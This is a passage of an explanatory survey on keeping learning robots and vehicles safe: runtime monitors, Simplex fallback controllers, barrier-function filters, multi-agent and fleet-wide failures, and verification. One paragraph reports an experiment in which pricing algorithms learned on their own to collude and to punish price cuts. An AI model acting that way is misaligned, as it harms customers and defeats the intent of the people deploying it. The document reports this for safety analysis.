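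$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$$

so the bet is fair. In the wind it is 1.065, and the score typically reaches 20, the alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, after about 67 moves to the right.

A monitor that did not track direction would probably miss the wind, because if the robot moves equally often both ways, 75% of its moves still succeed, as the model predicts. How well a monitor works therefore depends heavily on which data engineers give it. In grid worlds with wind, giving the monitor the robot's coordinates nearly doubled the number of mismatches it detected. Across all the tests, the general version missed 5.0% of the mismatches that an ideal monitor caught, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier designs.

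*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a Markov model and noisy sensor readings to estimate the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps. The model gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. This estimate is never too low if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. In a test with two robots, a model with a single probability for each transition underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the model with ranges almost never did.

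The ranges narrow to the true probabilities as data accumulate, but only if the engineers have listed the right states. When Skurka and colleagues left out some state variables in a simple board game, the monitor with ranges also underestimated the risk in many cases. On their largest model, with 21,520 states, the learning and testing didn't finish within 12 hours on a server.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds the model while the system runs. It logs the actions of a software agent based on a language model, assigns them to states that a developer has defined, and estimates the transition probabilities from how often each transition occurs. A model checker then regularly calculates figures such as the probability that the agent will finish its task. Koohestani demonstrates the method on a program that repairs software bugs, but gives no bound on the errors in these probabilities. The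 rule of three implies that the errors can be large for rare events.

A monitor that keeps learning can also drift. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests one that predicts failures of robot controllers and adjusts its alarm threshold after release. In one set of tests, the monitor caught 94% of failing runs when it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, but 29% when it adjusted after every run, presumably because it learned to treat failures as normal. Even with the better rule, false alarms rose from about 8% of successful runs to between 19% and 37% when several changes occurred together. The rule also requires a kind of label, because the robot must find out whether each run succeeded.

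| Monitor | What it needs on the device | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | uncertainty scores and stored labelled images | limit on false alarms, if uncertainty tracks error as assumed | a run through the stored images after each update |
| Cao and colleagues | the full physical state | limit on false alarms in each run | 0.43 ms per step |
| Kurečka and colleagues | the current state and action, from a finite list | limit on false alarms over the whole deployment | 6.5 ms per step in the slowest test |
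| Skurka and colleagues | sensor readings and a learned model | risk never underestimated, if the true system lies within the ranges | about 20 ms per estimate |
| Koohestani | logged actions and hand-defined states | none on the accuracy of the learned model | repeated model checking, which grows with the model |

The measured times come from desktop and server processors, and a drone's board would be slower. With 15 ms free in every 100 ms, the drone could check a barrier certificate for every image even if its board took ten times as long as the server. It could not compute a risk estimate for every image, because each one takes 20 ms. The most practical combination is probably a radar-based barrier check in flight and the uncertainty monitor while the drone charges, when seven minutes of recalibration delays nothing. The barrier check can trigger the fallback controller if its alarm comes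 early enough for that controller to act.

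## Can a simple fallback controller keep a learning system safe?

A simple fallback controller can keep a machine safe even if the learned controller changes every day, as long as the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible. The safety proof covers the fallback, the switching rule and the physics of the machine. It assumes that the sensors work and that the physical model is accurate, but nothing about the learned controller. In recent tests on real robots, errors in the physical model caused most of the problems.

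### Switching while recovery is possible

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software during operation, so it was meant from the start for software that changes.

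A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as backup. At every step, a decision module predicts the state the next command would put the machine in. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the machine executes the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can return the machine to normal operation without breaking a safety requirement on the way. A drone flying at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 m away is outside this region if its fallback can only brake and needs more than 5 m to stop, even though the drone has not hit anything yet.

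The learned controller can change without a new proof because the safety argument doesn't depend on its weights. If the machine is in the recoverable region, either the next command keeps it there or the fallback acts from a state in which it is known to succeed. This holds even if the network has just retrained or collapsed. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) calls this "lifetime safety", meaning safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds. Unlike a certified box of weights, which limits how the model may change, Simplex restricts the model's actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

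Unlike a statistical alarm, the decision module doesn't have to establish that the model has got worse, but it also does nothing to improve the model. If the learned controller's performance collapses, the fallback may end up running the machine permanently.

### How late can the switch come?

Suppose the fallback simply brakes. From speed $v$, with deceleration $a$ and a delay $\tau$ before braking starts, the drone needs a distance of

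$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. A delay of 0.1 s adds 1 m, and a delay of 0.5 s adds 5 m. The last column shows the highest speed from which the drone could stop in time if it detects obstacles at 8 m, as in the first section, with no extra clearance.

| Delay | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest speed with 8 m of warning |
|---|---|---|
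| none | 10 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 6.8 m/s |

At 10 m/s this drone cannot rely on braking, however quickly it switches to the fallback. It needs a fallback that swerves, or a lower speed limit. A slower monitor shrinks the region in which the guarantee holds, even if the fallback stays the same.

The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but the learned controller is still flying the drone then and may be speeding it up. If the drone accelerates at 5 m/s² for half a second, it reaches 12.5 m/s and needs 21 m in total to stop instead of 15 m. The decision module therefore has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give before the fallback takes effect.

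Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested this in simulation. A small robot had to cross an enclosure with four obstacles, which its main controller was designed to ignore. The fallback took over at the edge of the recoverable region, but the software could act only every 0.1 to 0.4 s, so the robot often crossed the edge between checks. In this setup, 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were safe. Borquez then moved the switching boundary outwards to cover any movement the robot could make in one interval, and 67 to 86 of every 100 runs were safe.

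The remaining collisions are surprising because the paper includes a proof that the earlier switch guarantees safety. Borquez explains that the fallback's steering was calculated as if it could change continuously, but the simulated robot had to hold each command for a whole interval. Most collisions were shallow, with a typical overlap of 6 to 16 mm. The boundary came from a grid with 2 cm spacing, so rounding may also have contributed.

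### Correcting the command instead

A safety filter doesn't hand control to another controller. It makes the smallest correction to each command that keeps the machine in a safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of the remaining safety margin that is zero at the edge of the safe set. The margin may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what is left:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

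The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. Because the permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, the margin never becomes negative.

$h$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus the drone's braking distance. The table compares the two designs at 10 m/s, with no delay and $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Simplex | Safety filter |
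|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | any command | acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | any command | no acceleration |
| 15 m | 5 m | any command | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 m | full braking | full braking |

The filter starts earlier and acts more gently, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the solving time is hard to bound for some machines, and that the problem may have no solution if several limits conflict. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the measured state can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors.

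These calculations can run on a small board. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three real flights in which a filter ran 250 times a second on a drone's onboard Jetson Orin NX. The drone was told to fly in a straight line through an area with nine cylindrical obstacles, and the filter steered it around those in its way. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights did not test its perception.

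Filters can also interfere with good decisions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. Because the filter considered only the current distance and closing speed over a single time step, it intervened in harmless encounters and disrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned. The alternative is to give the policy worst-case estimates of the situation and trust its response, but then safety depends on the policy again and has to be rechecked after every update.

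### Tests on real machines

Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A neural network ran under Linux on three cores of a chip, and the monitor and fallback ran under a real-time operating system on the fourth. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both operating systems, isolated them from each other. The monitor calculated an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. After a hard push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback recovered it.

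The monitor also checked whether the network's outputs were fresh, so a missed deadline could trigger the fallback as well as a bad command. This helps on boards whose timing nobody can bound, because only the fallback's side needs a timing guarantee. On the network's side, the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available. The two sides also share a chip, and a hypervisor can't stop heat from one core slowing another.

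In a second test, a rover drove along a corridor with speed limits that tightened as it approached an obstacle. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety stop triggered within one 100 ms sensor period. The rover also finished the course when the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. However, they had set the side limits close to the rover to avoid false stops in the narrow corridor, and they justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s. The safety argument therefore depends on the learned controller, which Simplex is supposed to prevent.

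In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a four-legged robot keep learning while it walked. The fallback takes over before the robot reaches the safety limit, to allow for computing and motor delays. The learner also trains on recordings of the fallback's recoveries. After 20 runs of 15 s each, the robot could walk safely with the fallback switched off. The complete system stayed safe under combined disturbances, including kicks, sudden loads of about 4 lb and communication faults. The evidence is mostly video and the number of trials isn't reported, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it fails.

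### Several fallbacks

A single fallback controller has to be cautious enough for every situation, so it can recover the system from only a small set of states. Jäger and colleagues gave two fallback controllers to a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The one designed for 1 m/s could recover from more states, while the one designed for 1.5 m/s recovered faster.

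Before the tests, calculating which states each fallback could recover from on bends of different sharpness took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During operation, the decision module checked only the upcoming bends and let a command through if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot could switch to the faster fallback once that fallback could complete the recovery.

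Predicting one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough in a simulation with exactly the physics assumed in the calculation. The robot stayed within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, even though a fault reversed its steering for three seconds. The table shows the real robot's largest deviations on circular tracks with injected faults.

| How far ahead the module predicts | 1 m/s fallback only | 1.5 m/s fallback only | Both |
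|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The calculation had left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead made up for this, but the researchers found how far ahead to look by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as proof. With a look-ahead of 0.75 s, the fallbacks took control 70 times without a violation. If those were independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4% of takeovers, by the rule of three.

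Adding the second fallback also caused a new kind of failure. At 0.5 s, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but with both, the robot broke the limit three times, when it switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery.

In three runs on an urban track, with a neural network driving and a prediction of 0.6 s, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m and needed about one short intervention per run. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst on an Intel i7 processor. The worst case was well within the 50 ms control period but almost 150 times the average, and the researchers have not explained the difference.

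### If the monitor can't see the obstacle

Like the barrier monitor, a decision module needs distance measurements that don't come from the learned detector. Nesti and colleagues' rover used a camera for its task, but its monitor relied only on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for cars. A conventional algorithm groups lidar points into obstacles. Geometry shows that, at distance $x$, the algorithm is certain to detect anything at least $kx + b$ high, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It is therefore certain to detect low obstacles only at close range, which limits how fast the car may drive. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds, the car brakes to a stop.

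The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and it covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a learned driver that missed an obstacle in its lane crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. But when the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed only one of ten routes because it kept braking unnecessarily.

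Their new design, which lets the safety layer use the learned model's lane detection, completed seven of ten. They argue that this preserves the guarantee because lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But in their test, both outputs came from the same neural network, so fog or a bad update could easily spoil both together. Their own analysis shows that the risk in that case can be higher than with the original design. For a model that keeps learning, it would be safer to leave lane detection out of the safety layer, or at least to freeze it.

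### If the physics is wrong

The recoverable region is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. In an earlier study, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues simulated 1.19 million recoveries and concluded that the robot would stray at most 0.68 m after a switch. In later simulations it strayed 0.94 m, because the test track had sharper turns than the random paths in the first simulations. This was still within the 1 m limit, but it left a margin of 0.06 m instead of the expected 0.32 m.

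Engineers can make the fallback more cautious or let it correct its model during operation. *LBA-CBF* (2026) does the latter with a filter on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The filter compares the drone's last few movements with 250,000 possible combinations of sideways forces and uses the one that fits best. It kept the drone clear of an obstacle while a hanging load swung beneath it, even though the disturbance kept changing. Mao and colleagues' fallback also updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. Its proof assumes that the remaining error is bounded, and a separate mechanism estimates the error and tries to compensate when it grows too large.

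These corrections make the fallback adaptive too, so engineers also need evidence about how it adapts. This evidence is much easier to get for a fixed list of forces than for a retrained network. But if a gust is stronger than any force on the list, even the best match will be wrong.

### If stopping is dangerous

A fallback that stops the machine is safe only if the machine can stay stopped. Bansal and colleagues make this condition explicit by requiring every safe action to lead to a state in which another safe action exists. A parked rover meets the condition easily, but a hovering drone meets it only while it has enough battery left to land, so the drone's recoverable region has to account for battery level. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, a risk that the assumption of stationary obstacles leaves out. If many machines stop at once, they can also block each other.

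A safety layer can avoid needless stops by telling the planner about the obstacle and letting it try again. In a separate simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer passed on the position of the missed obstacle and braked only if the new plan was still unsafe. The car completed 29 of 39 routes. In the similar test with an obstacle in the car's lane, it had completed none when the safety layer could only brake.

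A command that is safe for the vehicle can still ruin its mission, for example by using too much fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the remaining budget. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, and 44% of missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still be completed, 73% succeeded. Restricted-area violations fell from 31% to 15%, which would still be far too high for an area such as an airport.

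### If the system keeps switching

Switching too quickly between two controllers can destabilise a machine, even if each controller is stable on its own. The pendulum system avoids this by returning control to the learning controller only when the index falls to 0.1, well below the level at which the fallback takes over. Another solution is a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback. Jäger and colleagues' earlier study used a dwell time of 12.45 s, the longest recovery in its simulations.

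Such caution can remove the reason for having a learned controller. On a square track in that study, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed 1.4 m from the path. The fallback alone averaged 0.490 m/s, and the two together stayed within the limit but averaged only 0.492 m/s. At about 0.5 m/s, the robot covers roughly 6 m during the dwell time. The sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 m long, so the learned controller ran only briefly before the next corner.

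The benefit is larger when the fallback rarely has to take over. In a simulation of rough, icy ground, Mao and colleagues' robot completed a course in 45 s with both controllers and 56 s with the fallback alone. An operator can therefore monitor the learned controller, without labelling images, by tracking how often the fallback takes over. If takeovers become more frequent in familiar conditions, the learned controller has probably got worse.

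## Why can agents that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together because a test of one agent keeps its surroundings fixed, while real neighbours react to it. Those reactions may come late, or change if the neighbours learn. If the agents share a model, one unusual event can also stop them all. In the first section's example, each of the two approaching drones could avoid a post with 100 ms to spare, but a 50 ms delay in one brought them about 12 cm too close together.

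### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction and that no single agent's program specifies. Researchers disagree about whether it is a property of the group or depends on how an observer describes the group. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, illustrate the problem with six evenly spaced dots moving around a circle. The dots might be points on one rigid wheel, in which case there is no group at all. They might be six separate objects that the same outside force carries round without their reacting to each other, which is called nominal emergence. Or they might be six robots that turn one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they don't. The circle then comes entirely from their reactions, and this is weak emergence. (Strong emergence, where nobody can explain the whole from its parts, is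 mostly a topic for philosophers of mind.)

All three look identical from above, so Vega and Nowzari conclude that the classification depends on what the observer knows about the inner workings. Some researchers they cite hold that only the scale and scope of the observation matter, while others hold that an emergent phenomenon occurs regardless of what anyone knows about it.

For safety, the dispute matters less than the formal distinction behind it. In the nominal case, an agent's motion depends on its own state $p_i$, its own action $u_i$ and time:

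$$\dot p_i = f_i(p_i, u_i, t)$$

In the weak case it depends on $P$, the states of all the agents:

$$\dot p_i = f_i(P, u_i, t)$$

Engineers can cover the first form by testing one agent. For the second, single-agent tests cover only the neighbours' states that the testers included. The observer still matters in one practical way, because someone has to decide what to measure. For example, a monitor that checks only the distance between cars will not detect a traffic jam.

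### How the combinations grow

If each of $k$ robots can be in any of $|S|$ states, the group can be in any of $|S|^k$ states. The table assumes five states per robot. The last column applies if the robots are interchangeable, so that only the number of robots in each state matters.

| Robots | Group states | Group states if robots are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 35 |
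| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,001 |
| 20 | 9.5×10¹³ | 10,626 |

Checking every combination of states for 20 robots would take three years at a million combinations a second. Treating the robots as interchangeable avoids nearly all of that work, but this stops being valid once each robot retrains its own model, because two robots in the same state may then act differently. It can also fail for identical robots, because it often matters which one is nearest the object. These figures cover only the combinations of states, not the orders in which a group can pass through them.

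### Three robots find one object

Small differences in timing can put a group of agents into a combination of states its designers never intended. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (Limsila, Sharma and Garcia, 2025) studies this with three robots that share a search-and-carry task. Each robot wanders at random until it sees a possible target. If it confirms the target, it asks the others for their positions, plans a path for every robot and sends the paths out. The robots then converge on the object and carry it together to a set place.

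The design assumes that only one robot finds the object at a time. If two find it together, both start planning. In the formal description of the design, a planning robot sends paths but doesn't accept them, so neither planner can take instructions from the other, and the group's next action is undefined. In the original design, each of the three robots has four states, so the group has 64. In 10 of those, at least two robots are planning at once, so testing a single robot can't reach them.

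Limsila and colleagues built the group both in a simulator and with real robots, which used Nvidia Orin Nano computers and communicated over Wi-Fi. The table shows how long each step took and how much that time varied. The consensus step is part of the repaired design.

| Step | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection to consensus | 0.07 ± 0.02 ms | 1,589 ± 1,391 ms |
| Object detection back to idle | 129 ± 3 ms | 1,698 ± 1,414 ms |
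| Consensus to path finding | 160 ± 5 ms | 99 ± 58 ms |
| Path finding to path following | 31 ± 2 ms | 116 ± 57 ms |

The flawed group reached the faulty combination both in simulation and on real robots, but more often on the real robots. Limsila and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in timing, which on the real robots was about as large as the average times. But detection also took far longer on average on the real robots, which would make conflicts more likely even without variation. A real robot needs about 1.7 s to confirm an object and plan the paths, compared with 0.03 s in the simulator. If a second robot comes across the object at a random moment in the 20 s after the first, the chance that it does so before the first has sent its paths is about 9% on real hardware and under 0.2% in simulation. A team that tested only in simulation could easily have missed the flaw.

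The repair adds a consensus step. All the robots keep the same priority list. When a robot confirms an object, the robot with the highest priority announces itself and waits for every other robot to acknowledge the message before planning. The result depends on the order of the messages, not on how quickly they arrive, so it should stay the same if the computer or radio changes. After the repair, Limsila and colleagues saw no faulty combinations in either version.

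That is good evidence that the repair fixes this flaw, but it doesn't establish how reliable the group is. The researchers knew about the flaw in advance, and they report neither the number of runs nor how often the original design failed. If they had made 100 runs without a fault, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of 3%. They also assume that the number of robots is fixed and that none sends false messages. A robot that drops off the network could leave the others waiting for its acknowledgement. The researchers argue that such a robot can rejoin and update its list, but they did not test this. The extra state is also a drawback, because going from four states per robot to five multiplies the number of group states for 20 robots by almost 90.

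### Disturbances that grow along a chain

In a line of vehicles, each can follow the one ahead safely while the line as a whole is unstable. A simple model shows how. Each vehicle adjusts its speed to match the vehicle in front, after a delay $\tau$ for sensing and computing:

$$a_i(t) = k\,\big[v_{i-1}(t-\tau) - v_i(t-\tau)\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the acceleration of vehicle $i$, $v_i$ its speed, and $k$ how strongly it reacts. If the lead vehicle's speed rises and falls regularly with frequency $\omega$, each follower copies the wave and multiplies its size by

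$$g = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + \omega^2 - 2k\omega\sin(\omega\tau)}}$$

The delay appears only in the last term under the root. Up to a point, a longer delay makes the root smaller and therefore $g$ larger, because the follower is still speeding up when the vehicle ahead has begun to slow down. The table uses $k = 1$ per second and a wave that repeats about every six seconds.

| Delay | Size of the wave after one vehicle | After 20 vehicles |
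|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | 0.90 times | 0.14 times |
| 0.50 s | 0.98 times | 0.67 times |
| 0.63 s | 1.10 times | 7.1 times |

A disturbance that grows by about 10% per vehicle is hard to notice in a test with two vehicles, but after twenty it is about seven times as large. If the leader's speed varies by 0.5 m/s either way, then with the longest delay the gap in front of the first follower varies by about 0.55 m. The gap in front of the nineteenth varies by about 3.2 m, so if the vehicles keep 3 m apart, the nineteenth hits the eighteenth. Real vehicles have emergency braking, which this model leaves out, but hard braking would send a larger disturbance down the line.

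A single follower behind a steady leader settles with any delay below 1.57 s, so it would pass a test on its own at 0.63 s. The dangerous line here has 0.23 s more delay than the safe one, and adaptation can add nearly that much. In the scheduling example, an update on the same processor delayed one of the detector's answers by 0.19 s.

In this model, no wave can grow if $k\tau$ is at most 0.5. Engineers can therefore prevent such growth by halving $k$, but each vehicle then reacts more weakly when the one ahead brakes.

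### Learners that change one another's data

When several agents learn in the same place, drift in one agent's behaviour changes the environment for the others. Each model may fit its own recent data perfectly while the group moves towards an outcome nobody wanted.

Suppose two delivery robots meet every day at a narrow doorway. Each has learned that they collide if they set off at the same moment, so each aims to wait 10% longer than the other usually does. If one has stopped learning and always waits 2 s, the other settles at 2.2 s and the problem is solved. If both keep learning, the first moves to 2.2 s, the second moves to 2.42 s, and after 20 updates the wait has reached 13.5 s. Every update stayed within the intended 10% margin, and each robot's predictions about its partner were accurate when it made them. An engineer who tested either robot against a recording of the other would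 find nothing wrong.

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers, each with its own learning program. In every round each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the round before, and learned by trial and error which choices brought it the most profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The measure of the outcome was

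$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the two acted as a monopoly. Competition gives 0 and full collusion gives 1.

The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. They also learned to punish price cuts. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other did the same, and both then returned to the high price over the next few rounds. With four sellers the measure fell to 0.56, which is still far from competition.

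Testing each program separately would not have shown a fault. Against a seller with a fixed price, a program learns the most profitable response, since punishment or reward can't change what that seller charges. The result comes from a simulated market, though, and learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, more than two robots would ever get at one doorway. A large fleet that pools its data could collect that many encounters much sooner.

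### When a whole fleet stops

A group can also fail without its members interacting, if they all share a model, a rule or a network connection and one event makes it fail. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose each of 100 cars stops unexpectedly once in 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, the chance that ten cars stop in any given hour is about 1 in 6×10¹⁶. If only 1% of the stops come from a cause that affects every car, the entire fleet stops about once every 11 years. Each car stops at the same rate in both cases, so engineers can't distinguish the two fleets by testing single cars.

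Three robotaxi incidents show the difference between interaction and common cause. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them had touched at low speed while making multi-point turns, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third came from the other direction and apparently stopped when it sensed them, as described in KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). This was interaction, because any one of the cars would presumably have left the street without trouble if it had been alone.

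At least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours. A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to halt on the spot. That explanation is plausible but unofficial. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). So many cars stopping at once across a city suggests a common cause, and a car alone on an empty road would probably have stopped too.

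The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo (2026) later gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

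Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many the dark signals caused.

The common cause was a shared rule combined with a blackout that affected every car. A single Waymo in the same blackout would have received its confirmation promptly, but the waits grew long because many cars were competing for the same staff, much as tasks compete for a processor. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 38 arrive each minute, the waits stay short. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after 12 minutes a new request takes three minutes to reach the front. An increase from 38 to 50 requests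 a minute can therefore turn a short pause into a blocked intersection.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He argues that to clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waiting for confirmation was cautious for each car alone, but dozens of cars waiting at once could obstruct the ambulances and fire engines that are needed more during a blackout.

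These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Failures from interaction need coordination, such as the consensus step or a rule for which agent backs out of a dead end first. Failures from a common cause need agents that differ or can manage without what they share. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that the cars there send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut, but the region marking is also a new input shared by every car, so a wrongly marked region would affect them all.

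The same dilemma applies to learning. If a fleet shares one model, through federated updates or a central release, one bad update reaches every device. If each device trains its own model, a bad update can do less damage, but engineers have to consider how every pair of models might react to each other, which for 1,000 drones means almost half a million pairs.

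## How can the behaviour of a group be verified?

Engineers can verify a few properties of a group, mainly that its agents don't collide, if they know how each agent moves and what it will and won't do. For small groups, they can check every combination of the agents' states. For larger ones, they have to prove properties of each agent separately and then show that these together imply the property for the group. After an update to one agent, the group's proof still holds only if that agent behaves as assumed in the other agents' proofs.

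### Checking every state

A model checker is a program that starts from a group's initial state, follows every step that any agent could take next, and continues until it finds no new states. If it reaches a forbidden state, it lists the steps that led there. The three search-and-carry robots that failed when two of them found an object at the same time had only 64 combinations of states, so a model checker could have found a path to the faulty ones almost instantly. The simulator's timing made the flaw rare, but a model checker would still have found it because it tries every order of events.

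Larger groups have far too many combinations for this. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) also discusses whether a proof for $n$ robots still holds when one robot joins or leaves, such as when a drone leaves to recharge. It describes a swarm in which one robot's wheels stopped turning while everything else on it still worked, which held the whole swarm in place. A robot that failed completely did less harm. A model checker finds such cases only if the model includes robots that have partly failed.

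If all the agents are identical, engineers can sometimes verify a property for every group size at once. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) shows how to calculate a cutoff, the number of agents engineers need to check to know that the property holds for any number. Suppose robots share a doorway and each may enter only when it sees that the doorway is empty. Checking two robots is enough to rule out collisions there in a group of any size. If two robots could collide in a group of 200, they could also collide without the other 198, because removing robots never makes the doorway fuller.

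*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) analyses only what each robot senses nearby, which avoids having to list the states of the whole group. Each robot moves only while its neighbours stand still. Under that rule, engineers can prove that the robots never collide, that the swarm never splits up, and that it eventually forms the intended pattern.

All these proofs require agents that follow a known program. A cutoff also requires the agents to stay identical, which they don't if each one retrains its own model.

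### Estimating the chance of failure

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and calculates the chance of reaching a forbidden state. The result is exact for the model, but the program still has to work through all the states. Statistical model checking instead runs a simulation many times and counts the failures. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) explains that the checker only has to run the simulation and observe the results, so the agents can contain neural networks.

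*ProbTest* (2025) gives a common formula for the precision of such an estimate:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2k}}$$

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent runs, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. These numbers don't depend on how many agents are in the group, so a group of 20 needs no more runs than a group of three, although each run takes longer. If engineers need only an upper limit on the failure probability, they can use the rule of three, by which 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

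These figures describe the simulator. With the search-and-carry robots, 18,400 simulated runs would have given a precise but far too low estimate of how often two robots plan at once, because the real robots plan much more slowly. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) allows for some difference between the runs used to derive the guarantee and later runs, but in its drone-swarm test the runs differed only in reference speed, which was 5.9 instead of 6.

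### Contracts between agents

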